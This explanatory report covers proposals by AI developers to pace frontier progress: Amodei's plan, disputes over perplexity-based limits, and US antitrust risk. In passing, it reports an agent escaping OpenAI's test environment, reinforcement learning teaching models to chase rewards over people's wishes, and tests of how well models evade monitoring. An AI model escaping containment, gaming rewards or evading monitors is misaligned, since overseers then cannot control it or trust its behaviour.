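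His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

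The plan leaves Chinese companies out of the second step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation. China's Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global Al governance system". That description is wrong about the third step, which includes China. But a Chinese developer could fairly object that its American competitors would have settled the standards before anyone consulted it.

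American critics had other objections. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect large companies from new ones. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

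In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and proposed a law setting speed limits on AI that improves itself. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that this fear may be exaggerated. If Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, and American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese developers would go six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. This wouldn't work if American companies slowed their research but kept releasing everything they had.

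Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down alone. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that doesn't talk to its competitors may therefore lose business by being more cautious than they are, or be less cautious without knowing it.

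### Agreeing on a limit but not on how to measure it

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

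They did suggest a measure called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is also lower for better models.

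Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but thought loss alone would make a poor limit because it describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models.

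| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. It might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards instead of doing what people want. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

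Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. They still think such a limit would do some good, though less than other proposals.

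Kaplan would have developers test finished models, measure how well the models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and wait before using a new model to build its successor. These checks are better measures of the danger, but outsiders would need much more access to confirm them. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

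The exchange did at least bring some secrets into the open, and neither company needed a private meeting to share them. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, so a cap on computing at that level would have allowed them.

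### What competition law forbids

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn price fixing and output limits without considering their benefits, but they weigh the good and bad effects of other cooperation, such as setting a technical standard. A promise by competitors to hold back better models could look a lot like an output limit. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

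On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one. Their case would be much stronger if the companies had agreed on a common limit.

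Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss the pace of development. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The car industry's history supports both halves of that advice. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a technology-sharing agreement to delay installing pollution controls. An exemption could let AI companies misuse cooperation in the same way. But in 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It dropped the investigation within months, but an AI company could reasonably fear the same treatment from an administration that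 dislikes talk of limits.

Whether the law is a reason or an excuse depends on what a company is refusing to do.

| Step | Legal risk under US competition law |
| --- | --- |
| Publish its own safety tests, or pause its own training | Very low, since it needs no agreement |
| Let a competitor test its released models | Low |
| Warn competitors about an attack or a dangerous flaw | Low; regulators said so about cyber threats in 2014 |
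| Join competitors in asking Congress for a limit | Low, since the law protects joint lobbying |
| Agree with competitors on a common safety test | Moderate, since courts would weigh its effects |
| Agree with competitors when to train or release models | High without a new law |

A company that cites competition law to avoid anything in the first four rows is making an excuse. The law is a real obstacle to what is in the last row, and Amodei was right to ask for help with it. For the rows in between, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and a company that never asks probably has little interest in finding out.

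Companies can use export rules as an excuse in the same way. The rules may prevent an American company from giving its model to a Chinese rival, but they generally don't cover published research, so the two companies' scientists can still discuss that research.

### Whether government talks need the companies

The June order against Anthropic shows how much power a government has over a developer, but also how much it depends on companies for information, since Washington acted on a warning from Amazon. This dependence also weakens the incident channel, because officials will need a company's engineers to tell them how to stop its agents. An exchange on testing would have little substance without the people who run the tests.

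Companies can't replace the governments either. In September six technology executives, including Amodei, Brockman and Musk, signed a White House accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside audits, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The president's approval wouldn't protect the signatories in court if their meetings produced an agreement to slow down, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal government support doesn't make such an agreement legal.

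Beijing probably has more control over its developers than Washington has over American ones. Highload reports that Beijing blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus and told companies to seek approval before taking American investment. If the two governments ever agree on limits, Chinese companies will most likely comply, at least in public. Washington would need a law that also covers the companies that stayed out of the accord. Without one, an American company could lawfully ignore limits that its government had promised Beijing to keep.
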